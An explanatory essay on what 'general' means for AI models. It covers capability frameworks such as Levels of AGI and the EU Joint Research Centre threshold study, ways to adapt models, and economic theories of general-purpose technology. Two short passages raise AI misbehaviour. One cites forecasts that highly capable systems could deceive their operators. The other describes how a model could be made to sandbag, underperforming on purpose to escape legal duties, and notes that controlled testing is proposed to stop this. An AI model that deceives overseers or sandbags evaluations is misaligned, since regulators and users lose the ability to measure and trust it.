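# General-Purpose AI: Capability Levels, Breadth of Adaptation and the Regulation of Foundation Models

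## What "general" means when applied to an AI model

People who call an AI model "general" may mean that it performs well on many kinds of task, or that other people can put it to many uses, including ones its developer never planned. The first meaning comes from research on artificial general intelligence, where some researchers rank systems by capability level. The second comes from economics, where electricity is the standard example of a general-purpose technology. Lawmakers have used both meanings, and the European Union's AI Act combines them in a single definition.

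Often the same model is general in both senses. But the two can come apart, and a pair of real models shows how far.

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model up to then. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model solved 93.9% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software engineering tasks, and scored 94.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions that experts answer correctly and most other people do not. It was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic decided against a general release. Roughly 50 organisations had access at first, and Anthropic added about 150 more in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). They could use the model only for cybersecurity work. Outsiders could not download it, so none has published a modified version.

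Qwen2.5-7B is a small language model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2024. Its page on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, reports a score of 45% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. This is a different test from the ones above, but Qwen2.5-7B is clearly the weaker model. Its developers at Alibaba advise against using this version for conversation without further training. The page shows 683,940 downloads in a month, and Hugging Face lists 2,625 models that users have built from the chat version alone. Some of these are minor, such as the user githubear's *Qwen-2.5-7B-BLOCK-FT*, which has an empty description and four downloads in the past month.

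Mythos Preview is far more general in the tasks it can perform, but Qwen2.5-7B is a far more general base for building other models. A weak model can have thousands of others built from it, partly because of how developers make these models and what others can do with them afterwards.

### Foundation models and how developers train them

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, Stanford University, 2021) introduced the term "foundation model" for a model that its developer trains on broad data, usually by self-supervision on a large scale, and that people can then adapt to many different tasks, for instance by fine-tuning it.

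Self-supervision means that the training data supply their own answers, so nobody has to label them by hand. The developer takes an enormous body of text, hides a word, has the model predict it, and adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output, also called parameters) so that the next prediction is slightly better. To predict missing words in all kinds of text, the model has to build some internal representation of how language and its subject matter are structured. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains that this representation then serves tasks for which nobody trained the model. By contrast, engineers who want to repurpose a model built only to score loan applications usually have to start from scratch.

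The size of this effort has a standard measure, training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per weight per token, a token being a word or a fragment of one:

training compute ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

Training a model with 7.6 billion weights, the size of Qwen2.5-7B, on ten trillion tokens would take about 4.6 × 10²³ operations. Regulators like training compute because it is easy to define and measure, but Wang and colleagues think it is often a poor proxy for the harms regulators care about.

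The Stanford group considered calling these models "general-purpose models" but decided against it. They wrote that the name captured the range of tasks but missed "their unfinished character and the need for adaptation". A foundation is something other people build on. That description was almost literally true in 2021, when the typical model did little of use until an engineer had trained it for a particular job. It is still true of the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. It fits Mythos Preview less well, because a security team can type in a request and get useful work back at once. The group's objection is still relevant because much of what a model ends up doing depends on people other than its developer, which a test score doesn't capture.

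### Four ways to adapt a model

The cheapest way to adapt a general-purpose model is prompting, or describing the task in ordinary words. Bommasani and colleagues singled out GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, because it could take on new tasks this way although nobody had designed it to. Today, a security team might paste in 5,000 tokens of code and ask for a list of flaws. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page lists prices for the model, a successor to Mythos Preview, starting at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those rates, the request and a 1,000-token reply would cost eight cents, plus the charge for any intermediate reasoning.

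Fine-tuning goes further, because it changes the weights. The adapter (whoever builds on the original developer's model) continues the training on a smaller set of examples of the desired behaviour. Alibaba's own chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, is a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B. A modest project might use 20,000 examples of 500 tokens each, or ten million tokens in all. By the rule above, one pass through them takes about 4.6 × 10¹⁷ operations, a millionth of the compute in the original training example. A data-centre chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would finish in about twenty minutes. The job needs more than one chip, because ordinary fine-tuning takes around 16 bytes of memory per weight, or some 120 gigabytes here. Prices vary, but such chips rent for a few dollars an hour. Even with several failed attempts, the computing bill would be roughly tens of dollars,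 which is usually less than the cost of preparing good examples.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, gets rid of most of the memory problem. A model's weights sit in large tables. LoRA leaves each table *W* as it is and trains two thin strips, *B* and *A*, whose product has the same shape as the table:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* measures 4,000 by 4,000, it holds 16 million numbers. With strips 16 numbers wide, *B* and *A* together hold 128,000, or 0.8% as many. Training still requires running the whole model, so the number of operations falls by much less, but the frozen weights need only about two bytes each. A 7.6-billion-weight model then takes up about 15 gigabytes and fits on one high-end gaming card. A hospital could keep one copy of Qwen2.5-7B with two add-ons of around a hundred megabytes each, one for discharge letters and one for billing codes. Training either add-on would cost a few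 dollars in rented computing.

The remaining way to adapt a model is to connect it to tools, such as a search engine, a database or a program that runs code, without changing its weights. Anthropic's Claude Security product, for example, uses a model to scan a company's software and suggest repairs. At the Mythos 5.2 prices, a job that reads a million tokens of code and writes 100,000 tokens costs $12, on top of the engineers' time to build the connections. Tools can change what a model can do. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them.

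People make heavy use of adapted models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 21% of the downloads it tracked on Hugging Face to fine-tuned models, 16% to models given further general training, and 4% to compressed copies.

### Models, systems and access to the weights

A model is a file of weights together with the program that runs it. People use a system, which combines a model with an interface, instructions, filters and tools. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic sells to the public, and Claude Mythos 5.2, which it reserves for vetted organisations, are the same underlying model. They differ in their safeguards, which block or limit Fable's work in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. A system can also run on more than one model, as Claude Security has.

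Generality makes risk harder to judge from a model alone. Bommasani and colleagues observed that the social impact of a particular system with particular users is easier to reason about than that of a foundation model that might be used anywhere.

A benchmark, such as SWE-bench Verified or GPQA Diamond, is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed method of scoring. Benchmarks allow comparison between models, but each score applies to a model in a particular set-up. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, Mythos Preview scored 82% under the standard time limits. When Anthropic used a corrected version of the tasks and allowed four hours for each, the same model scored 92.1%.

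Who can adapt a model, and how, depends largely on who has the weights. A developer that keeps the weights closed stores them on its own servers and sells access over the internet. Outsiders can write prompts and connect tools, but they can fine-tune the model only if the developer offers that as a service. The developer can also watch for misuse and cut people off. In 2026 the US government ordered the suspension of access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took them offline until the order was lifted. Nobody could suspend access to Qwen2.5-7B this way, because its weights are open, meaning anyone may download them, and copies are already on computers all over the world.

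A model can have open weights without being open source. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a survey of open language models, counts a model as open-weight if its weights are available on Hugging Face, whatever the licence and however little else the developer reveals. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data that the official definition of open-source AI requires.

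Mozilla estimates that the best open models are about four months behind the best closed ones. Hugging Face's autumn survey found a gap of two to five months, as 凤凰网 reported in *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). If this gap holds, anyone with enough hardware will be able to do with an open model, within half a year or so, what only a few vetted organisations can do with a closed model today.

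### Repurposability, downstream breadth and reach

People tend to conflate three things when they talk about "wide use" of a model. Repurposability is how easily and widely people could adapt the model to uses its developer did not plan. Downstream breadth is the range of distinct uses they have already adapted it for. Reach is the number of people who interact with it directly.

A model can be easy to repurpose even if few people use it. K2-Horizon-375B came out on 4 September 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone modify and resell it. Adapting a model this large takes several servers, but many companies and universities can rent them. In the days after its release, Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open models, showed about 1,200 downloads, compared with 410,100 for GLM-5.3, which came out the same day under its developer's own licence. Low uptake is common among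 open models. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the site's own mid-year figures, gives the share of models with fewer than 200 lifetime downloads as 85.6%.

High breadth with low repurposability is harder to find, since a model that nobody could adapt would have no adapted versions. The closest case is Google's BERT, from 2018, one of a handful of models from which researchers derived almost all the leading language software of its time. By current standards, BERT is awkward to repurpose. It cannot follow a written instruction or compose fluent text, so each new use requires labelled examples and a training run. Its reach is also low. Google Search had some 4 billion users when Bommasani and colleagues described BERT as one of its signals, but those people were using a search engine, and probably few of them knew that BERT was part of it. They were still exposed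 to its errors, which is a reason not to treat reach as a count of everyone a model affects.

A model can have high reach but only one use. For example, a bank might put an assistant in its app for twenty million customers. The model would run on the bank's servers, answer questions about accounts and refuse everything else, and outside developers would have no access to it.

None of the three is easy to measure, and breadth may be the hardest. The usual proxy is the number of derivatives, which are models built from another model. Lambert and Brand leave out derivatives with five or fewer lifetime downloads, along with copies that users have only repackaged to run on their own machines. On that basis, Qwen models accounted for 69% of new derivatives in February 2026. The Next Web's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* pointed out that Alibaba claims more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives,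 while Hugging Face counted 151,448. By December, 凤凰网 put the figure above 170,000. Even a perfect count would measure versions rather than uses. A hundred slightly different chatbots all have the same use. A company may also find a new use for a closed model through prompting alone, which adds no derivative to Hugging Face.

Download counts are an equally unreliable measure of how many people use a model. Automated software tests download the same file repeatedly, and a firm that downloads a model once may serve it to millions of people.

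These distinctions matter for two questions. The first is the empirical question of whether harm is most closely tied to a model's capability level, its repurposability, its downstream breadth or its reach. The second is which of these should trigger legal duties, such as testing a model or reporting accidents. The answers may differ, because regulators need a legal trigger that can be measured in time to act. A developer knows a model's training compute and benchmark scores before release, but nobody can count its adapted versions or users until afterwards, when a model with open weights can no longer be recalled.

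## Generality as a level of capability

A developer can test a finished model before any copy leaves the developer's servers, and then decide whether to release it, restrict it or hold it back. Anthropic decided to restrict Mythos Preview at this stage. A rule that applied only once a model had users or adapted versions would have come too late to affect that decision, which is a good reason to define generality by capability.

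Capability also affects what a criminal could do with a model. Someone who wants to break into a hospital's network would get far more help from an obscure model that can find software flaws than from a popular chatbot that can't. Breadth increases the risk because an attack takes several skills, such as finding a way in, writing an email that fools the staff and working out which records are worth stealing. A model that is good at only one of these leaves the rest to the attacker. Similarly, an AI agent that works without supervision can do damage only through tasks it is able to carry out.

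Capability does not depend on commercial success. A model that sells badly because its developer priced it too high is no less dangerous for that. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024) made this a principle in *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper better known as "Levels of AGI". They argue that any definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI at least as capable as a person at most tasks, should "Focus on Potential, not Deployment". A system that could do an accountant's job should count as able to do so even if the law forbids anyone to employ it.

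Under these arguments, a model's capability limits the harm it could do. The arguments give no estimate of how much harm will follow, and they depend on measuring capability across many kinds of task, which has turned out to be hard.

### The Levels of AGI grid

Morris and colleagues reviewed nine definitions of AGI and related ideas, from Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950 to a 2023 claim that chatbots already qualified. They concluded that a useful definition needs to measure both performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. They proposed a grid with six levels of performance and two of generality, narrow and general.

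| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software | Online marketplaces where people do small tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT in 2023 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
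| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None yet |

From level 2 upwards, systems are compared with adults who have the relevant skill. If 100 working translators sat a test, a model that beat 50 of them would be Competent at translation, and one that beat 90 would be Expert. To be a Competent AGI, a system has to reach the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills, but it need not do anything physical. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins better than any scientist but does nothing else, so it is placed at the highest level of narrow AI. In September 2023, ChatGPT was Competent at short essays and simple coding but Emerging at most other tasks, so its overall level was Emerging.

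Morris and colleagues also link the grid's levels to different risks. Below the Expert level, they expect most harm to come from people misusing AI systems or making mistakes with them. They associate Expert AGI with job losses, and the top two levels with extreme dangers such as a system deceiving its operators. Some risks should fall as systems become more capable and fail at fewer tasks. These forecasts are plausible, but the paper has no data on actual harm. They also warn against judging risk from capability alone, because the people who design and use a system decide how much autonomy it has, and they may prefer to give even a very capable system little.

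A bigger problem is that the grid has no test. Morris and colleagues did not specify which tasks should count or what share of them a system must pass, saying only that the share would be very high but probably below 100%. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, whose criticism *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises, object to having just two columns. They propose five degrees of generality, the highest being for a system that can do the full range of human cognitive tasks.

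Without a test, people can disagree about the same model's level. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, declared that the AGI era had begun, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who helped write the grid, disagreed. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), Legg doubted that Astra met even OpenAI's own definition, which requires doing most economically valuable work, and gave a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028. Todd points out in *Do we already have AGI?* that the grid's 2025 update still put the best systems at Emerging.

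### Scoring a model against an educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to quantify generality. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, psychology's standard classification of human mental abilities. Researchers developed the theory over decades by studying which test scores tend to correlate.

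The list has ten domains, each worth 10 points out of 100:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about unfamiliar problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving them
- vision
- hearing
- speed

Each domain consists of smaller abilities that are scored separately. Speed, for instance, has ten one-point abilities, such as reading quickly, reacting to a signal and drawing circles with a mouse.

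On this scale, GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, and nine out of ten for general knowledge. Like GPT-4, it scored zero for storing long-term memories. It could not retain new information from one day to the next unless someone supplied it again. Developers work around this by giving models very long transcripts or a search tool, but Hendrycks and colleagues think this hides the weakness.

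The scores are now old. The project's page lists no model after GPT-5, so GPT-6 Astra and its rivals have no official score. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, who worked on the definition, gives a 50% chance of a score of at least 95 by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

It is debatable whether a model with no long-term memory deserves a score of 57. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to the equal weights, which let a system earn nine points for speed while remembering nothing. Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this. They say that other weights could be reasonable, that a system with 90 points and no memory would have a kind of amnesia, and that evaluators should publish all ten scores along with the total.

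Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, keeps the ten scores and changes how they combine. For scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the generalised mean is

*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean, in which a strength fully makes up for a weakness. As *p* falls, low scores reduce the result more. At 0 the formula gives the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the *n*th root, and at −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more. Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* between −1 and 1. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58 (a point above the figure in the current version of *A Definition of AGI*) to 24, and GPT-4's from 27 to 7.

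The lower figures look more precise than they are. Any profile with a zero in it has a geometric mean of zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, but replacing zeros with 0.1% would have given about 31%. The method is also very sensitive to the weakest domain. If GPT-5's memory score rose from 0% to 30%, its ordinary average would rise by three points, while its geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%.

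Whether a score should penalize gaps in ability depends on its purpose. A score meant to show whether a machine has a mind as well-rounded as a person's should penalize them heavily, but a score meant to track hacking risk should not, because a model that finds software flaws is dangerous even if it can't keep a musical beat. Hendrycks and colleagues seem to agree, since they define "Pandemic AI" and "Cyberwarfare AI" separately from AGI and note that some strategically important kinds of AI may arrive before it. A low AGI score is therefore no evidence that a model is safe.

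### Rival definitions from 2026

DeepMind proposed its own test in March 2026. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Morris and Legg, divides cognition into ten faculties. Several resemble the domains in *A Definition of AGI*, but the list also includes attention, social cognition and metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking). Evaluators would use private questions, so that the answers could not have been in any model's training data, and an independent body would check the results. The resulting profile would show how the system ranks against a sample of people on each faculty.

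Burnell and colleagues want to compare models with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, whereas the 2024 grid used skilled adults. The two groups can differ enormously in skill. Most adults in the broader sample cannot translate Japanese at all, so a model could beat 99% of them and still be worse than an ordinary professional translator. A claim of "99th percentile" performance therefore means little unless we know who was in the sample.

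The framework is also unfinished. The published profiles describe three imaginary systems, and Burnell and colleagues say that existing benchmarks have large gaps in their coverage of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. Those gaps matter for oversight because an agent that can't tell when a task is beyond its abilities is a concern, however good it is at mathematics.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, would rather drop the concept of AGI (*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, 2026). They deny that people are general. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the best chess player in history, yet any decent chess program beats him easily. They argue that people seem general to themselves because they don't notice the many tasks they are bad at. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have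 replied that a human brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory.

One proposal would replace AGI with a measure of how fast a system learns new tasks that matter. This measure describes how well the system itself learns. It doesn't cover whether outsiders have the access, licence or money to adapt the system, so it differs from the other meaning of "general", which is about putting a model to new uses. The old difficulty remains, because someone still has to decide which tasks matter.

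### A test for the EU's legal category

None of these definitions was written for a regulator. The most detailed proposal written for one is *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, a study by Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. They wanted to determine which models should count as general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. The study is outside advice, and the Commission has not adopted it as its position.

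It builds on a 2024 report that one of its four authors, José Hernández-Orallo, co-wrote for the same centre. On this account, capability and generality are separate but related. Capability is the difficulty of the tasks a model can manage in a given domain, such as logical reasoning. A model is general if it performs competently and consistently across a wide range of domains.

Burden and colleagues begin with 14 cognitive abilities and keep four that they consider most relevant:

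- attention and search, or finding what matters in a mass of information
- comprehension and expression
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction, which includes generalising from examples
- quantitative and logical reasoning

They take their questions from ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels), which Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). ADeLe contains more than 16,000 questions from existing benchmarks. A language model follows written rubrics to rate how much of each ability a question demands, and human reviewers have checked some of the ratings. For example, finding the one overdue invoice in a 200-page file might rate high for attention and low for reasoning, while a short logic puzzle would be the reverse.

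The evaluator then takes one domain at a time and works out how often the model succeeds at each level of difficulty. The evaluator leaves out questions that demand more of some other domain, because a wrong answer to a hard logic puzzle is weak evidence about attention. A model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose it gets 90% of level-2 questions right, 75% at level 3, 60% at level 4 and 20% at level 5. A straight line between the results for levels 4 and 5 crosses 50% a quarter of the way along, so the model's ability is 4.25.

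A system that succeeds half the time would be far too unreliable for a bank's customer-service assistant, but it can be enough to cause concern where a user can check the result and try again. Someone testing whether an exploit works, with even odds on each independent attempt, has a 97% chance of at least one success in five attempts.

ADeLe is an improvement on averaging benchmark scores. A score of 80% on an easy benchmark may reflect less ability than 40% on a hard one, but ADeLe puts both benchmarks on one scale. Evaluators can replace old questions with harder ones and keep the same scale. The ratings also help predict results on new questions. Given one question that a model will get right and one that it will get wrong, a predictor trained on ADeLe gives the first a higher chance of success at least 85% of the time. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the same ratings to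 estimate the risk of a wrong answer before the model answers.

The last step is to turn the domain scores into a yes or no. Burden and colleagues compare the same three means that Fourati used. A model with scores of 5, 5, 5 and 1 has an arithmetic mean of 4.0, a geometric mean of 3.3 and a harmonic mean of 2.5, so it meets a threshold of 4.0 only on the arithmetic mean. An alternative is to set a threshold for each domain and require a model to meet it in, say, three of the four.

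Real models turned out to be much more even than that. These are some of the 15 that the study covers:

| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Passes at 3.75 | Passes at 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | 5.26 | 5.19 | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 4.13 | 4.11 | 4.09 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.87 | 3.84 | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.73 | 3.71 | 3.70 | No | No |
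| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3.68 | 3.66 | 3.64 | No | No |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 3.63 | 3.60 | 3.58 | No | No |

At 4.0, a model with 14 billion weights qualifies as general-purpose, but Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, and GPT-4o, then one of the world's best-known AI models, do not.

The study's text does not match these numbers. It says that models people intuitively regard as general-purpose qualify at 4.0, and gives GPT-4o as the example. But GPT-4o falls below 4.0 on all three means, and Burden and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. They may have misread their chart, which goes up in steps of 0.25, as GPT-4o does pass at the step below, 3.75. Or they may have used "4.0" loosely for the middle of the range.

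The result remains odd under either explanation, because the 14-billion-weight model scores higher than GPT-4o on every mean, so any threshold that admits GPT-4o admits the smaller model too. Much of this is probably due to how DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made the model. It used distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one, in this case R1, which works through a problem at length before it answers. This approach helps with logic and mathematics, and ADeLe draws on many exam-style questions, including competition mathematics and law-school admission tests. The ranking may be right about those skills, but it is weak evidence that the small model is more general than GPT-4o, which can also interpret images and produce speech.

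### Thresholds, domains and human baselines

Which models in the study pass depends heavily on the threshold and hardly at all on the choice of mean. By the arithmetic mean, eight of the 15 models pass at 3.5, four at 4.0 and only one, OpenAI o1, at 4.5. The same models pass at each of these thresholds under the other two means.

Any cut-off produces some hard cases. This one is awkward because several models score within a few tenths of a point of it, and also because of developers' incentives. Companies usually want to do well on benchmarks, but here a slightly lower score could free them from legal duties, so they might make a model underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. To prevent this, Burden and colleagues recommend controlled test conditions. They also recommend reviewing the threshold regularly, but leave the authorities to set it.

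The choice of domains is also open to dispute, and the study acknowledges that "a different selection may be defensible". Its four domains leave out anything physical, as well as planning, social interaction and metacognition, which all matter for a model that acts on its own. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), by contrast, bases half of its generality score on sensing and movement. A text-only model with perfect marks in every cognitive domain would score 0.5 out of 1 on that measure but would easily pass the European test. The European proposal requires competence in only one medium, so GPT-4o gets no credit for handling images and speech.

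No theory of intelligence will settle which list of domains is correct. A regulator could choose domains by asking which abilities a serious accident or attack would require, but that would test for dangerous capability, and the resulting list might look quite different from one meant to measure general intelligence.

Human baselines raise a more practical problem. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no fixed meaning because people differ so much in schooling, culture and access to tools. Burden and colleagues hope to deal with this by recruiting a defined group and tying each ADeLe level to the share of people who can answer its questions. One person in ten would get a level 1 question right, one in a hundred a level 2 question, and so on. At level 4 the share would be one in 10,000, so an evaluator would need about 10,000 volunteers per question to expect a single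 correct answer.

The study's solution is to test people on easier questions and extrapolate, with help from experts on the hardest ones. This might work, but it puts the proposed legal threshold in the part of the scale with the least human evidence. The study calls level 3 "intermediate", even though only one person in a thousand can perform at that level. No one has yet calibrated the scores reported above against human performance, so for now 4.0 is a position on a scale of difficulty and shouldn't be read as a comparison with people. The scale can still rank models without a human baseline, but that ranking doesn't show that 4.0 is the right legal threshold.

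The legal definition requires a general-purpose AI model to be general, competent and capable of being integrated into a variety of other systems. Burden and colleagues assume for simplicity that any model that meets the first two requirements also meets the third. They mention a possible exception, a capable model that its developer has cryptographically locked to a single device.

For most capable models the assumption is harmless, because a model that can follow instructions is usually easy to connect to other software. Since the law requires all of these properties together, ignoring one can only make the category too wide. But under the study's method, being easy to build on also doesn't help a model qualify. BERT would be excluded at an early step because it cannot take instructions, even though other models have been derived from it. Llama 3.1 405B would fail at 4.0 even though anyone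 may download its weights, so if a hospital built a diagnostic assistant on it, the underlying model would not count as general-purpose under the test.

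## Generality as use across the economy

Economists who study technology call a technology general-purpose when a large part of the economy builds on it, and they look for most of its effects in the industries that use it. For example, a hospital that builds a diagnostic assistant on Llama 3.1 405B gains little from knowing whether the model scored 3.7 or 4.0 for general ability. Its patients' outcomes depend on how the engineers adapted the model, which records they connected it to, and whether the doctors check the output.

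*Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?* (Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis, 2022) recounts that electricity was first used mainly for street lighting and street railways. Most of the growth in productivity came later, after manufacturers had developed appliances such as the refrigerator and factory owners had reorganised their plants around electric power. An engineer testing a dynamo in 1885 could have measured its output precisely without learning any of this. The test also could not have shown how often bad wiring would burn down houses, because that depended on electricians and building inspectors as well as on the power station.

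*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the light bulb with the dynamo, a general-purpose technology. The light bulb raised output per hour, but its effect on growth faded once the market was saturated. A general-purpose technology raises growth for longer because people keep inventing things that use it.

On this view, regulators should judge how much a model matters by who has built on it. A mediocre model built into the claims software of a hundred insurers can harm more people than a much better one that fifty organisations use under supervision. Its mistakes may also be harder to spot, because all hundred insurers make the same ones.

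### Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg turned this idea into a formal model in *General Purpose Technologies* (1992), which the *Journal of Econometrics* published in 1995. They set three criteria:

- pervasive use: many sectors use the technology as an input
- continued improvement: it keeps getting better or cheaper
- complementary invention: when it improves, the sectors that use it get a better return on their own research

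In the model, one sector produces the technology and decides how much to invest in its quality, while many other sectors use it and decide how much to invest in inventions of their own. Each side's investment makes the other's more worthwhile. A better language model gives a law firm more reason to build a contract checker, and once law firms are paying for contract checkers, the developer has more reason to improve the language model.

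A toy version with made-up numbers shows where this leads. Suppose four sectors use the technology. Let *z* be the quality the producer chooses and *T* the amount of inventing each sector does. Each sector creates value of *T*(1 + *z*), which it splits equally with the producer. Inventing costs each sector *T*²/2, and quality costs the producer 4*z*². If everyone looks after their own profit, the best choices are

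*T* = (1 + *z*)/2 and *z* = *T*/4

If *z* starts at zero, the sectors choose *T* = 0.5. In response, the producer raises *z* to 0.125, which leads the sectors to raise *T* to 0.56, and so on until the process settles at about *T* = 0.57 and *z* = 0.14. If the producer and the sectors instead maximised their joint profit, they would choose *T* = 2 and *z* = 1, and their joint profit would be 4.0 instead of 1.9.

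The producer and users of a general-purpose technology invest too little because of two externalities, which are benefits that go to someone other than the investor. One is between the producer and its users, where whichever side invests bears the whole cost while the other takes half of the gain. The producer could demand a bigger share, but that would give users even less reason to invent.

The other externality is between users. When hospitals spend more on AI tools, the developer has more reason to improve its model, and law firms get the better model without paying for any of the hospitals' spending. If four more sectors joined the toy economy, *z* would rise from 0.14 to 0.33, and each of the original four would make about 36% more profit. Nobody pays the newcomers for this extra profit, so they ignore it when they decide how much to invest.

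The loop can also stall when a technology is changing fast. In *Deep learning, deep change?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2018) point out that potential users may then wait to adopt it, which delays the inventions that would make it useful.

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's reasoning about innovation and growth extends easily to safety. A developer that spends a month removing a flaw helps every bank and school that uses the model, but earns only part of what the fix is worth to them. It will therefore tend to spend too little on such fixes. This is an argument for legal duties of some kind, however the law divides them between developers and adapters.

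### Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar's criteria

The economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar proposed another definition in 2005. Rogers and Luccioni (2024), in *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, summarise it in four criteria. A general-purpose technology

- is a single, recognisable generic technology
- comes to be widely used across the economy
- has many different uses
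- creates many spillover effects

Only 24 technologies in history make the list, including the wheel, the printing press and electricity.

Lipsey and his co-authors require a general-purpose technology to be a single technology, a condition absent from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's three criteria. This stops people from bundling technologies together until the bundle is big enough to qualify. Lipsey and his co-authors also divide pervasive use into wide use and many uses, and require both. The light bulb is in almost every building but has one main use. Another technology could have dozens of uses, each confined to a small part of the economy.

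Spillovers are a looser requirement than complementary invention. The suburbs that grew up because of the car would count as a spillover, whether or not they made anyone's research more profitable. The four-part summary omits continued improvement, although the original definition says that the technology starts out with much scope for it. In 2018 the same three economists added a stricter condition, that the technology must have no close substitutes.

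### How economists have tested AI

Historians can apply these criteria to the steam engine because they know what effects it had. For AI, economists have had to find proxies for each criterion that they can measure now.

Klinger and colleagues took about 134,000 research papers, mostly in computer science, from an online archive. They used an algorithm that finds clusters of related words to pick out the papers on deep learning, the many-layered neural networks behind today's AI. Deep learning passed all three of their tests because it was growing fast, spreading into new fields and having an impact there. But papers show what interests researchers, who may take up a method long before any business does.

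Patents are a step closer to the market. Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence as a General Purpose Technology with Patent Data*, studied US patents granted from 1990 to 2019. They measured improvement by the growth in AI patents, and complementary invention by the variety of technical fields to which patent offices assigned each group of patents. For pervasive use, they looked at which other fields cited AI patents and calculated

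generality = 1 − (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²)

where each *s* is one field's share of the citations. If four fields each supply a quarter of the citations, generality is 0.75. If one supplies 85% and the other three 5% each, it falls to 0.27.

AI showed all three characteristics, but how strongly depended on which of four methods Hötte and colleagues used to identify AI patents. A keyword search found 67,187 patents and gave the strongest growth and generality. The US patent office's machine-learning method found 595,047 and gave the weakest results overall. Only 1.36% of the patents found by at least one method were found by all four. Other recent technologies proposed as general-purpose did about as well as AI. Hötte and colleagues take this as support for their measures, but it could also mean that the tests are too easy.

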